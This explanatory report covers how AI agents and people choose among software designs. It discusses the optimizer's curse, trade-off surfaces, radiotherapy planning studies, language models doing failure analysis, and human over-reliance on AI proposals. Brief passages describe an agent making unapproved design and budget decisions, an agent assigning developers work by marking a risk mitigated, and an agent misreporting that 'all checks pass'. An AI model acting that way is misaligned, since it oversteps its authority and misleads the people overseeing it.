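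*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof of the general case. If *c* is the option with the highest estimate and *b* is the truly best option, then *c*'s estimate is at least as high as *b*'s, and its true value is at most *b*'s. So *c* is overrated by at least as much as *b* is. The error for *b* averages zero because nobody picked *b* for its high estimate, so *c* can't be underrated on average.

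The overrating is worst when the options are equally good. If the true values of three options lie one standard deviation apart, the best-looking one is overrated by 0.54 on average and is truly the best 73% of the time. At two standard deviations apart, it is overrated by 0.21 and is truly the best 92% of the time. Smith and Winkler (2007) give these figures in a correction to the original paper, which had 0.22 instead of 0.54. Shared errors also reduce the overrating. If the agent has misjudged how many orders the shop ships, all its cost estimates may be wrong in the same direction, which doesn't favour any one design.

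As the statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), picking the highest estimate can still be the best available strategy despite the curse. The mistake is to believe the estimate afterwards, for example by promising customers the recovery time estimated for the chosen design.

Choosing the design with the highest estimate can be a mistake when some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose designs typically score around 60 points, with a standard deviation of 10. The agent rates a familiar design at 70 with an error of 5 points, and an unfamiliar one at 76 with an error of 15. Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with the score expected beforehand, which here is 60. The familiar design keeps 100/(100 + 25) = 80% of its lead over 60 and ends up at 68. The unfamiliar one keeps 100/(100 + 225) = 31% and ends up at about 65, so it now ranks below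 the familiar design.

Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the prior expectations. He examines an alternative that needs none, in which the architect sets a minimum value and chooses the design that can absorb the largest errors and still reach it. With a minimum of 60, the familiar design can absorb an error twice its usual size, while the unfamiliar one can absorb only about 1.1 times its usual error. But with a minimum of 73, only the unfamiliar design qualifies, so this method also depends on a number a person has to choose. To use either method, the architect needs to know how uncertain each estimate is, which a table of single figures doesn't show.

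### Three ways preferences can enter

Even with perfect figures, choosing a point on the surface requires someone's preferences. That person can state them before the search, after it, or between rounds of searching.

Preferences set before the search may be weights, such as "a minute of recovery counts as much as €5", or a ranked list of goals. *Advantages and limitations of navigation‐based multicriteria optimization* (Howard, Meara and colleagues, 2025) describes radiotherapy systems that compute a single plan from a "wish list" of fixed limits and prioritised goals. This takes people little time, but they must state what they would give up before they know what is possible, which Howard and colleagues note is hard to do precisely.

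When the choice comes after the search, the agent computes the surface and a person picks from it. In the alternating method, the agent shows designs 1 and 4, the architect says that 40 minutes is too long and €340 is too much, and the agent returns with 2 and 3. Radiosurgery planners have often worked this way, changing the importance of each goal and running the computer again until they like the plan. *A parallel algorithm for generating Pareto‐optimal radiosurgery treatment plans* (da Silva, Hernández Escobar and colleagues, 2026) aims to replace the repeated runs by computing hundreds of differently weighted plans quickly enough for planners to explore them while the patient waits.

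A person can have the right to decide in all three arrangements, but what they decide differs. Someone who sets weights approves a formula and may be surprised by the design it selects.

### What weights can miss

Weights have a more serious defect, because some undominated designs don't come out best under any weighting. Suppose three designs each have two figures to be minimised, such as hours of maintenance a week and minutes of recovery time: A (1, 9), B (6, 6) and C (9, 1). No design dominates another, so all three are on the trade-off surface.

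If the first figure has weight *w* and the second has weight 1 − *w*, the weighted scores are 9 − 8*w* for A, 6 for B and 1 + 8*w* for C. B beats A only if *w* is below 3/8, and beats C only if *w* is above 5/8. No weight satisfies both conditions, because the point halfway between A and C is (5, 5), which is better than B on both figures. Whatever the weights, either A or C scores at least as well as that point, and therefore better than B.

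An architect who wants a balanced design might weight both figures equally. A and C then score 5 and B scores 6, so the agent proposes one of the two extremes. Any other weighting would also produce A or C, so the architect might conclude that no compromise existed.

This is easy to avoid once someone knows about it. The architect can set a limit on one figure and minimise the other. If recovery can take at most 7 minutes, B and C qualify, and B needs less maintenance. Or the agent can minimise the worse of the two figures, which is 9 for A, 6 for B and 9 for C. It can also list the whole surface, which is practical for 48 designs but not for 49,152.

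### Clinicians on a computed surface

Radiotherapy provides the best evidence of what happens when people choose from a trade-off surface. A treatment plan has to balance two conflicting goals: a high dose to the tumour and a low dose to the organs around it. In the usual workflow, a specialist planner works out a compromise and the physician approves or rejects it at the end, much like an architect who receives a single plan. With a computed surface, the physician instead moves sliders, one for each goal. Improving the plan on one goal makes it worse on others, and the displayed dose changes immediately.

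The software can blend two neighbouring plans, so the gap that hides B matters much less here. Software teams don't have this advantage because they can't, for example, blend a relational database with a key-value store.

In *Improved Planning Time and Plan Quality Through Multicriteria Optimization for Intensity-Modulated Radiotherapy*, Craft, Hong and colleagues (2011) planned treatment for ten patients with brain or pancreatic cancer, both with and without a trade-off surface. Planning took 12 minutes on average with the surface and 135 minutes without it. The physicians themselves spent more time when using the surface, 8.6 minutes instead of 4.8. When they compared each patient's two plans without knowing which was which, they preferred the one made with the surface in all ten cases.

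That result shows the value of having a surface, but it doesn't show who should choose from it. Müller, Shih and colleagues (2017), in *Multicriteria plan optimization in the hands of physicians*, came closer to testing this at the same hospital. They took 22 earlier patients whose planners had already used a surface, and had physicians choose a new plan for each of them. Two weeks later, the physicians compared the plans blind:

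| Cases and judge | Preferred the physician's plan | Preferred the planner's plan | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 brain tumours, judged by the physician who chose the plan | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 prostate cancers, judged by the physician who chose the plan | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| The same 10 prostate cancers, judged by a second physician | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Physicians more often preferred the planner's compromise to the one they had picked themselves. The numbers are too small to show that either group chose better, the physicians considered every plan acceptable, and they had little training with the sliders. But the results do not support the idea that the person with the right to decide will choose better simply by choosing in person.

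Both physicians were qualified, yet they leaned in opposite directions on the same ten pairs. Howard and colleagues cite a later study in which cancer specialists agreed with each other about plan quality no more than they agreed with medical physicists, and individuals were not always consistent with themselves. Kierkels, Visser and colleagues (2015), in *Multicriteria optimization enables less experienced planners*, found that measurably lower doses to healthy tissue did not lead to higher ratings from two specialists.

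The physicians in Müller and colleagues' study came to understand their cases better by making the choice themselves. They commented on trade-offs as they moved the sliders ("that was a good deal"). In one brain case, the physician at first saw a limit on the brainstem dose as a constraint, but exceeded it after seeing how it reduced tumour coverage. Planners usually treat that limit as fixed, so a planner or an agent would probably have kept to it.

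The extra time was modest. Physicians spent an average of 10 minutes on a prostate plan and 16 on a brain plan, and got faster with practice. By the later cases, prostate plans took about as long as the usual review and brain plans took roughly 30% less time, though the researchers estimated the usual times from interviews. The task is still demanding, with 9 sliders for an average prostate case and 15 for a brain tumour. *A new strategy for volumetric-modulated arc therapy planning* reports that results at this stage vary appreciably with the physician's experience.

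A computed surface can also look more definite than it is. Howard and colleagues ran the same calculation ten times for one patient, and only seven runs showed that a certain dose limit was within reach. The plan on the screen also differs slightly from the one the machine can deliver, and for one patient the difference pushed the dose near the spinal cord over its limit, so the planner had to start again. If an agent tells an architect that no design recovers in under 10 minutes for €200, the architect should likewise ask for a second search.

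### Inferring the weights from past choices

If people choose inconsistently, an agent might do better by learning their weights from past choices and picking the design itself. In principle, if a team once chose a design like 2 over designs like 1 and 3, the agent can infer that the team values a minute of recovery at between €1.20 and €6.67, and each further choice narrows that range.

The radiotherapy results lend this idea some support. Müller and colleagues think the planners did well because they were experienced and had good working relationships with the physicians. These planners had probably learned what the physicians liked. Averaging over many past choices also removes some of the noise in each one, so an agent's estimate of a physician's preferences could be steadier than any single choice the physician makes.

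But planners see a similar prostate case every few days, whereas a shop chooses the database for its notification service once. Few teams make enough comparable design decisions to estimate even one weight, let alone six. Past choices may also be poor evidence of what the team values. If the developers approved most of the agent's earlier proposals without much thought, the agent will infer weights that reproduce its own defaults. If the team once chose a balanced design like B, no set of weights can explain the choice, so the agent will treat it as a mistake.

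A different problem is that earlier choices may not show what the shop would prefer in a new situation. Suppose the shop decides to use the same service to warn customers about suspicious payments. A minute without notifications would then matter far more than it did when the service only sent parcel updates, but the earlier choices don't show how much more. The agent could estimate the financial loss, but the shop would still have to decide how much it cares about its customers' losses.

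Stakeholders also disagree, and an inferred weight hides this. Suppose the person who pays the bills values a minute of recovery at €1 a month and would take design 1, while the developer on call values it at €10 and would take design 3. The average, €5.50, selects design 2, which neither would have chosen. That may be a fair compromise, but averaging is a decision about how much one person's money counts against the other's sleep. The record of past choices usually shows only what the team did, not who gave way.

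In radiotherapy, too, it matters whose choices the agent learns from. Howard and colleagues cite two studies, one by Müller and colleagues, in which physicians, to protect the rectum, accepted poorer coverage of the target area than planners did. An agent trained on the planners' finished plans would reproduce the planners' priorities.

An inferred weight is more useful if the agent asks the team about it than if the agent uses it to choose for them. The agent can report that the team's earlier decisions imply a value of about €4 per minute of recovery, that design 2 is best at that value, and that design 3 becomes better above €6.67. The developer on call can then object to a specific number.

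## Simulated failures as evidence about a design

The recovery times in the comparison of six designs are for failures where something stops and later starts again. They don't cover errors like a message that goes out twice or reaches the wrong customer. An agent can look for such errors in every design before anyone builds it, but how much its findings should count depends on how it got them.

A simulated failure is one found by analysis or simulation before the team builds the system. Analysis derives the failure from the design. For example, if a queue resends any message that isn't confirmed within 30 seconds, and the email provider sometimes takes 40 seconds to confirm, some customers will get two emails. A simulation runs a model of the system, so it can also estimate how often this happens, provided the model's assumptions hold. Engineers can also break something in a running system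 on purpose, which gives evidence about the real software, but only after the team has built at least part of the design. An agent may list simulated failures next to mere guesses, such as "the queue might lose messages", in equally confident prose, so the architect should ask where each one came from.

### Three methods

In failure mode and effects analysis, a team maps a process and lists what could go wrong at each step, with causes and effects. It scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for likelihood and for how hard it is to detect. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number from 1 to 1,000, and the team looks for ways to reduce the highest numbers. In the notification service, the program could crash at night and leave the queue to fill up. The team might score this 6 for severity, 3 for likelihood and 8 for detection, which makes 144. An alarm on the queue's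 length could cut the detection score to 2 and the risk priority number to 36.

Such an analysis takes time that people often don't have. In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, a study of children's hospital care, staff proposed 19 topics in six months and completed eight analyses. They dropped seven of the other topics for lack of time.

System-theoretic process analysis starts from the losses people want to prevent. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, explain that it targets accidents in which every component works as designed but the components interact unsafely. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, set out its four steps. The team defines the losses and the hazards that could lead to them. It draws a diagram of which components control which others and what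 feedback they get. It then asks how each control action could be unsafe, and finally what could cause that. For the action "send the notification", the third step might produce this:

| How the action can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| It doesn't happen | The program takes a message from the queue and crashes before sending it |
| It happens when it shouldn't | The program sends an email that the customer already has |
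| It happens too early, too late or in the wrong order | "Delivered" arrives before "shipped" |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The program gives up retrying during a long email outage |

One cause of the duplicate email is a lost confirmation from the provider, which leads the queue to hand out the message again, as designed. An analysis limited to broken parts could miss this. A systematic analysis, however, generates many cases. Raeisdanaei and colleagues calculate that a small system with 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe actions and 320 scenarios.

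Fault injection, which companies such as Netflix practise as "chaos engineering", needs a running system. *ChaosEater* (2025) describes a four-phase cycle. Engineers first state a hypothesis, for example that 95% of notifications will still arrive within 60 seconds if one of the service's machines stops. They then stop the machine, compare the measurements with the hypothesis, and change the system if the hypothesis was wrong. Earlier tools mostly automated the experiment and the analysis. ChaosEater uses language models for the whole cycle, including the repair. If its agent responds to a failed test by adding a second copy of the database, it has made a design decision and spent part of the €400 budget.

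### Language models as failure analysts

Early results were poor. Qi, Zhao and colleagues judged in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) that ChatGPT's analyses could be inadequate without human intervention. *ThreatModeling-LLM* (2024) compared the output of three earlier AI threat-finding tools with reference answers, and all three had a recall below 30%.

More recent studies have used stronger models and very different tests. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) gave their own GPT-5-based tool the design diagrams of two applications with deliberate security holes. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) used four models to look for failures that earlier expert analyses of a radiotherapy planning system had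 missed. Raeisdanaei and colleagues asked GPT-4o to identify unsafe control actions in a textbook case. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) had four older models write hazard worksheets from a diagram of industrial piping.

| Study | What the models found | What they got wrong | Who or what judged |
|---|---|---|---|
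| Adamov and colleagues | 65 of 70 known weaknesses | Missed 5; no count of false alarms | An expert |
| Nair and colleagues | 79 new failures among 190 candidates | 44 meaningless or irrelevant, 67 duplicates | A team of experts, by consensus |
| Raeisdanaei and colleagues | 39 correct and useful actions out of 50 | 5 incorrect, 6 useless | A requirements engineer |
| Lee and colleagues | 19–37% valid scenarios | 63–81% invalid scenarios | Comparison with an expert's worksheet |

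Microsoft's rule-based tool found only 39 of the 70 weaknesses, so the model was a large improvement. But applications built for security training contain well-known kinds of weaknesses, and GPT-5's training data may have included descriptions of these two, although Adamov and colleagues changed the applications' names. Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues (2025) reported less favourable results in *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools*. They compared 56 threat models from six AI tools with the work of human novices and experts, and found the tools especially weak on expert-level threats.

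Software did the matching in that benchmark, which makes its scores harder to interpret because a text can resemble a good analysis without being one. In the study by Lee and colleagues, the worksheets were more than 86% similar to the expert's, yet most of their scenarios were not valid. In *From Documents to Database* (2025), a small model given complete equipment guides found 84% of the failure locations in expert analyses, with 99% precision. These scores need the same caution because software did the matching there too, and the locations show where a machine can fail but not how.

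It's also difficult to count how many failures a model invents, because the experts' lists are incomplete. In *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs*, models found plausible threats missing from the 745 in the reference data. Other inventions are easier to recognise. Tetteh and colleagues describe AI tools that cite nonexistent safety standards and write constraints too vague to test. Their own tool creates an empty slot for each way each control action could be unsafe, and the model must either fill it or explain why that combination doesn't apply. The resulting list covers every combination for the actions in the diagram, but leaves out any action the diagram omits.

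Models are less reliable at judging how much a failure matters. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on hazard analyses from the car industry, all involving a car that accelerates without being told to. The models were very good at naming the people at risk, but the best score for reproducing the causal chain was 0.20 out of 1. The models also had to rate severity, exposure (how often the situation occurs) and controllability (whether the driver can still prevent harm), from which the industry's safety standard derives a risk class. On a measure that counts every class equally, the best model scored 0.26 out of 1. A few hand-written rules did better than 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

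The models put 15% of the cases that needed special safety measures into the class that needs none. When the prompt told them to write out their reasoning first, the share rose to 41%. In the radiotherapy study, by contrast, models exaggerated the risks, giving the 79 new failures an average risk priority number of 110, while the experts' average was 36. A team therefore can't correct an agent's ratings by always raising or always lowering them.

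### What 300 clean runs prove

Suppose an agent simulates 300 days of orders for one design and no day goes wrong. If the true chance of a bad day is *p*, and the days are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The team can rule out a failure rate much above 1%, which still allows three or four bad days a year. This upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean runs. To show with the same confidence that a bad day happens at most once in ten years, the agent would need about 11,000 clean runs.

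Computing time is cheap, so making 11,000 runs may be easy, but making them independent can be hard. If the agent replays ten recorded days 30 times each and every replay of the same day ends the same way, it has effectively made ten runs, and the bound is 26%. The bound also covers only the simulated conditions. If these represent 95% of days and nobody knows what happens on the other days, such as the day of a big sale, the bound for all days is about 6%.

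Testing more designs also makes it more likely that one will have a clean record by chance. If each of the 48 designs had a 1% chance of failing on any given day, there would be a 91% chance that at least one got through 300 days without a failure. If two designs have clean records, the runs can't show which is safer.

### When risk scores mislead

Multiplying scores can put risks in the wrong order because the steps on a scale from 1 to 10 don't stand for equal amounts. The table compares two failures of the notification service, with invented figures:

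| | Customers get duplicate messages | Customer data reach a US server |
|---|---|---|
| Severity × likelihood × detection | 3 × 8 × 5 = 120 | 9 × 2 × 5 = 90 |
| How often it happens | 200 times a year | Once in ten years |
| Cost each time | €2 | €50,000 |
| Average cost per year | €400 | €5,000 |

The duplicates get the higher score, but the data leak costs more than ten times as much. A severity of 9 is three times a severity of 3 on the scale, whereas the actual costs differ by a factor of 25,000.

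Real rankings have similar oddities. In the experts' top ten from Nair and colleagues, misunderstood training material scored 9 for severity, 8 for likelihood and 1 for detection. The product, 72, ties with importing an outdated treatment plan (6 × 2 × 6) and ranks below biased output for some ethnic groups (5 × 7 × 3 = 105). This order makes sense only if someone notices nearly every misunderstanding in time.

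Teams also choose the score at which they must act. The hospital department in *Safety in MR-enhanced daily adaptive SBRT Radiotherapy* treats anything below 125 as low risk, based on its own experience. The team in *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy* examined everything scoring 100 or more, partly to keep the number of cases manageable. A failure that scores 105 would get further attention from the second team but not necessarily from the first. Scores also depend on the rater. In *Real-time gated proton therapy*, the highest score from any individual in one group was 320, but the highest group average was 207.

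### A critic with the same blind spots

A team can ask the agent to criticise its own plan, or give the plan to another model. An agent judging its own plan may show self-preference, the tendency to rate one's own work too highly. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that a model may also score its own answers higher because they are better, so researchers need an independent judgement of quality to measure the bias.

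Self-preference doesn't always appear. Kakran and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash judge architecture evaluations, including some it had written. For one of the two methods, it gave its own evaluations the lowest relevance score, while human raters gave them the highest. In the car-safety benchmark, Wu and colleagues had a Qwen model and GPT-5.5 judge the output of Qwen models, and the two judges agreed with human experts about equally well. But Wu and colleagues measured agreement by correlation, which would not change if a judge added the same bonus to every answer from its own model family.

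Shared mistakes are a more serious problem, because a critic can be perfectly impartial and still overlook what the planner overlooked. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which reduces nine votes to the equivalent of

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent votes

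All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between more accurate models and between models from the same developer. Using a different kind of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built specifically for making decisions and found that their errors were correlated too.

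If a planner and a critic each miss 20% of failures independently, together they miss 4%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.391, together they miss about 10%. The critic then still catches half of what the planner missed, but it would catch four-fifths if the misses were independent.

None of these experiments involved designs, and people also disagree on some of Kohli's items. The results of Adamov and colleagues come closer. GPT-5 missed 9 of the 63 weaknesses in the larger application with one prompt and 11 with another. It missed five with both prompts, whereas independent misses would have overlapped on only one or two. Part of the overlap may come from weaknesses that are hard to see in any design diagram.

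Telling a model to be sceptical does not give it new knowledge. Kakran and colleagues gave their agents conflicting personalities so that they wouldn't simply agree, but the same model played every role within each run. Evidence from outside the models is more likely to reveal a shared blind spot. It may come from a developer who has run queues for years, or from a fault injected into a prototype if someone other than the planner chooses the fault. Incident reports also help, but they have gaps. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) notes that voluntary aviation reports under-represent catastrophes, because they mostly describe events that people noticed and survived.

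### Which risks to accept

Every design for the notification service can fail in some way, so even a perfect list of failures wouldn't determine which one to use. With a direct call, an order update can be lost while the service is down, whereas a queue keeps the update but may deliver it to the customer twice. The shop has to decide whether it would rather risk missed updates or duplicates.

Someone also has to decide who bears the risk. Lee and colleagues found that the safeguards their models proposed were mostly procedures, with few technical measures. For the notification service, a procedure might be checking the queue every evening, and a technical measure might be a second machine that takes over automatically. The shop would have to pay for the machine, whereas the procedure would take up the four developers' evenings. If an agent marks the risk as mitigated because of the procedure,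 it has assigned the developers that work without asking them.

These choices begin before the analysis. In system-theoretic process analysis, a harm counts as a loss only if it matters to stakeholders, so the analysis omits any harm that no participant cares about. The participants are usually designers, managers, engineers and operators. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), which studies the use of algorithms by public authorities, proposes also including outsiders committed to the public interest. One of its examples of a loss is a citizen losing eligibility for benefits.

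Whether a risk is acceptable also depends on local conditions. Nair and colleagues showed the top failures they had identified to two groups of users in South Africa. The worst was that staff might skip a check because they assume the software has already done it. Both groups recognised the danger, but said their medical physicists and oncologists were already assigned checks that made it less likely. The same list could justify a redesign at a clinic without those checks.

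### The objection from a perfect simulation

One could reply that all this is due to poor simulations. If a simulator predicted exactly what each design would do over the next five years, the team could simulate all 48 and choose the best.

Better simulation would settle some arguments. A developer who opposes the key-value store because it might fail every week would have no reason to object after learning that it fails once a year. But a simulator might show that one design will delay 300 notifications a year and wake a developer twice, while another will delay 30 and wake a developer nine times. Neither design is better on both measures, so the choice would still depend on the team's preferences.

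The team could state those preferences in advance by assigning a penalty to each outcome, then let the agent pick the design with the lowest total penalty. In car safety, a table already gives the risk class once engineers have rated severity, exposure and controllability. But the people who wrote the standard decided what each combination of ratings should require, and engineers still have to supply the ratings.

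The objection is right about decisions where the team has already agreed how to weigh the possible outcomes. If everyone agrees how bad a late message is compared with a duplicate, an accurate simulator can set the waiting time between retries, and nobody needs to review the number. Choosing the database is harder because the right choice also depends on whether the service will later carry payment warnings, which is for the shop to decide.

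## Deference: when approval is no longer a choice

Deference means adopting the agent's option because the agent proposed it, without judging its merits oneself. The shop can defer in this way even if it keeps the right to choose its database. If the agent recommends the key-value store and the architect clicks "approve", the click looks the same whether the architect compared three databases or never opened the plan.

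| What the architect does | Did they judge the plan? | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Weighs a good plan against two others and approves it | Yes | Agreement |
| Approves a good plan unread | No | Deference |
| Approves unread a plan with a flaw they would have noticed | No | Deference and over-reliance |
| Reads the plan and considers only variations on it | Yes, starting from the agent's design | Anchoring |
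| Rejects a plan that is better than their own | Perhaps | Under-reliance |

Over-reliance means following the agent when it is wrong and one's own judgement would have been better. An architect who accepts a flawed plan without reading it closely has deferred, but has not over-relied if a close reading would have missed the flaw. One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence. For example, a developer might believe the agent's summary that "all checks pass" while a failed load test is open in the next window. Anchoring, the pull of a first proposal on later judgement, differs from deference in that it affects people who are thinking hard about the problem.

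### How studies measure reliance

In most experiments, a person answers a question, sees the AI's advice and then answers again. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI when they should, and 20 of them used a sequence like this. The simplest measures are how often the final answer matches the advice and how often people change their answer to match it.

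Matching answers are poor evidence of deference. Suppose an architect and an agent each answer 100 yes-or-no questions, each is right 80% of the time, and the architect never sees the agent's answers. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64 questions and both are wrong on 4, so they agree on 68 even though the agent has no influence on the architect. The traditional scoring method, which ten of the 22 studies used, would count the 4 shared errors as over-reliance because the architect's final answer matches the agent's wrong advice.

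Another ten studies looked only at cases where the person and the AI disagreed. The first measure is how often people switched to the AI's answer when they were initially wrong and the AI was right. The second is how often they kept their own answer when they were initially right and the AI was wrong. Someone who always defers scores 100% on the first measure and zero on the second, and someone who ignores all advice scores the reverse.

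This method needs a first answer, but architects seldom write down their own design before opening the agent's. Records of their work usually contain only approvals and rejections, which are hard to interpret. Kwon, a journalist writing for Aerospace America, describes a six-month trial in which dispatchers at Alaska Airlines accepted 32% of the routes an AI tool suggested. The dispatchers may have rejected good routes or had information the tool lacked.

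The experiments also differ from design work in their participants and, in some cases, the AI. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 used novices and seven used a simulated AI. Many asked participants how much they trusted the AI, but their answers don't measure what people do. A developer with a deadline may distrust an agent and still approve its plan.

### Why a better judge may still accept

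People can defer to an AI without being lazy or trusting machines too much. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) shows with a short model that a fully informed, rational person may accept advice from an AI whose judgment is worse than their own.

Let *a* be the chance that the AI is right and *h* the chance that the person is right after working on the question. A right answer earns a reward *R*, a wrong one costs a penalty *L*, and working on the question takes effort worth *c*. The average results are:

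- Accept the advice: *aR* − (1 − *a*)*L*
- Work it out: *hR* − (1 − *h*)*L* − *c*

Accepting is at least as good when (*a* − *h*)(*R* + *L*) ≥ −*c*, which means

*a* ≥ *h* − *c*/(*R* + *L*)

Suppose a right answer earns 100 points, a wrong one earns none, and thinking the problem through subtracts 10. An architect who does the thinking is right 85% of the time, and the agent is right 80% of the time. Accepting the agent's answer earns 80 points on average, while thinking earns 85 − 10 = 75. The architect therefore accepts, despite being the better judge, and would keep accepting until the agent's accuracy fell below 75%.

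Higher stakes reduce the advantage of accepting the agent's plan. If a wrong answer also loses 100 points, accepting and thinking both earn 60, so the architect has no reason to prefer either. If it loses 300, accepting earns 20 and thinking earns 30, so the architect thinks. Accepting becomes more attractive when thinking takes more effort. A forty-page plan takes longer to judge than a two-page one, so an agent that writes at length encourages acceptance even if its design is no better.

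This is a misalignment of incentives, as Holstein and colleagues call it, only when one person reviews the design and another lives with the result. If the same person does both, 80 points are better than 75, and deferring is sensible. But a reviewer who approves the notification service unread saves an hour, while the developer on call has to deal with the extra failures.

The model also leaves out the architect's option of reading the agent's plan critically without designing everything again. Checking a plan can take much less work than designing one, and it keeps whatever the agent got right. The model's conclusion therefore applies most directly when checking takes nearly as much work as designing.

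Holstein and colleagues then tested whether a different reward would change people's behaviour. They gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted pictures into 16 categories. For each picture, participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and chose to accept the answer or solve the picture themselves. There were three payment schemes with the same maximum of £1.80:

| Payment | Accepted the AI's answer | Overall accuracy | Accuracy where people usually beat the AI |
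|---|---|---|---|
| 6p for each right answer | 51% | 64.3% | 50% |
| 3p, plus 3p for any right answer of one's own | 13% | 63.2% | 48% |
| 3p, plus 6p for one's own right answer when the AI was unsure | 20% | 65.3% | 57% |

Paying people to think made them accept far less advice, but it improved the results only when the bonus went to questions where their judgement was likely to help. Even then, they finished fewer pictures and reported a higher mental load. In the group that got a bonus for every answer, 45% of decisions fit a pattern in which people chose to solve the picture and then entered the AI's answer, compared with 17% in the group without a bonus. Some had surely reached the same answer themselves, but others wrote that they went through these steps to collect the money.

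People without a bonus were also selective. They accepted 73% of the AI's answers on pictures where it usually did better and 22% where people usually did better. The displayed confidence probably helped them, but a generated plan seldom comes with a reliable confidence figure. The experiment varied the reward and not the effort, so it shows that incentives affect reliance without showing how much of the original 51% came from a wish to save effort.

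### Pilots with a proposed route

A much older experiment is closer to an architect's work than classifying pictures, which takes seconds and has one right answer. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) asked 30 airline pilots to reroute flights around bad weather. Like architects, the pilots were professionals who had to choose a plan when goals conflicted. They averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying experience.

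Each pilot used one of three versions of a planning tool. In the first, pilots sketched routes on a map, and the computer worked out the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes. The second could also find the shortest route that met the pilot's limits on turbulence and rain, if the pilot asked. The third had both functions and also proposed a route as soon as each case began. Ten pilots used each version, and all of them worked through the same four cases.

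The researchers designed the third case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, so that the computer would recommend a poor route. The computer treated the weather forecast as certain, so it proposed an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms that might grow together, although a western route was safer.

| Version of the tool | Chose the poor eastern route | Worked out clearly different routes in detail |
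|---|---|---|
| Sketching only | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Proposal on request | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic proposal | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Smith, McCoy and colleagues wrote in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, an account for NASA, that a design with an automatic proposal led four times as many pilots to accept a poor change of route. That ratio is correct for these groups, but it compares four pilots with one. If the automatic proposal had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large in the same direction about 15% of the time.

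Nine of the ten pilots with automatic proposals worked out alternatives in detail, more than in either of the other groups, so most were not approving the proposal unread. Several of the misled pilots drew a western route but rejected it because the forecast showed moderate turbulence at some altitudes near the end. They then went back to the computer's route without asking what would happen there if the forecast were wrong. One of them said afterwards that he would prefer the western route. Layton and colleagues considered "overreliance" too shallow a label for this. In this report's terms, it looks more like anchoring, because the pilots kept the proposal as their fallback while requiring alternatives to be free of faults.

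The first case offers stronger evidence that a proposal changes what people choose. Of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer, 18 took the one it suggested. Only two of the ten who had to sketch their own chose that route, and six flew farther from the storm. Drawing a route leg by leg made pilots zoom in on the point where it turned towards the storm, and they began to wonder aloud whether the weather might move. Pilots who received a finished route mostly looked at it on the national map, where it seemed fine. All the routes were acceptable in this case, so the proposal did no harm, but it removed the step that had made the other pilots think about uncertainty.

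Pilots working without proposals also chose poor routes. In the second case, four of the ten sketching pilots flew south of a storm into headwinds, which took about 8 minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three of the sketching pilots had not looked at the wind map. With a computer's help, 19 of 20 pilots found the better northern route. In the third case, one sketching pilot went around the entire storm and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed. The researchers picked the third case because the tool handled it poorly, so the 40% who followed its bad proposal are not a measure of how often such a tool misleads people in ordinary use.

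The fourth case resembles the choice among the notification service's undominated designs. A northern route was about three minutes shorter, and a southern one stayed farther from a storm that was drifting north. A third of the pilots went south. Layton and colleagues saw no objective way to decide who was right, so nobody can count how often pilots relied too much on the proposal. A researcher could still test whether the proposal shifted the choice. Seven of the ten pilots who received an automatic proposal went north as it suggested, compared with five of ten in each of the other groups. That difference is too small to mean much.

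*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, a follow-up report, describes the same experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan routes from the ground. Smith et al. (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, considered both professions and concluded that a suggestion early in a person's own work affects how they assess the situation and the alternatives. A poor suggestion can strongly push them towards a poor decision, so giving a human the final say is not a reliable safeguard.

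### Following a chatbot that is wrong

The pilots' tool was a specialised program with a known weakness, but people can now ask a chatbot about almost anything. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) studied what happens when a chatbot gives wrong answers. In three experiments, 1,372 people attempted puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the obvious answer is wrong but a little thought reveals the right one. Some participants worked alone, while others could consult a chatbot that had been instructed to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. The wrong answers sounded confident, and participants did not know about the manipulation (Wharton Executive Education, 2026).

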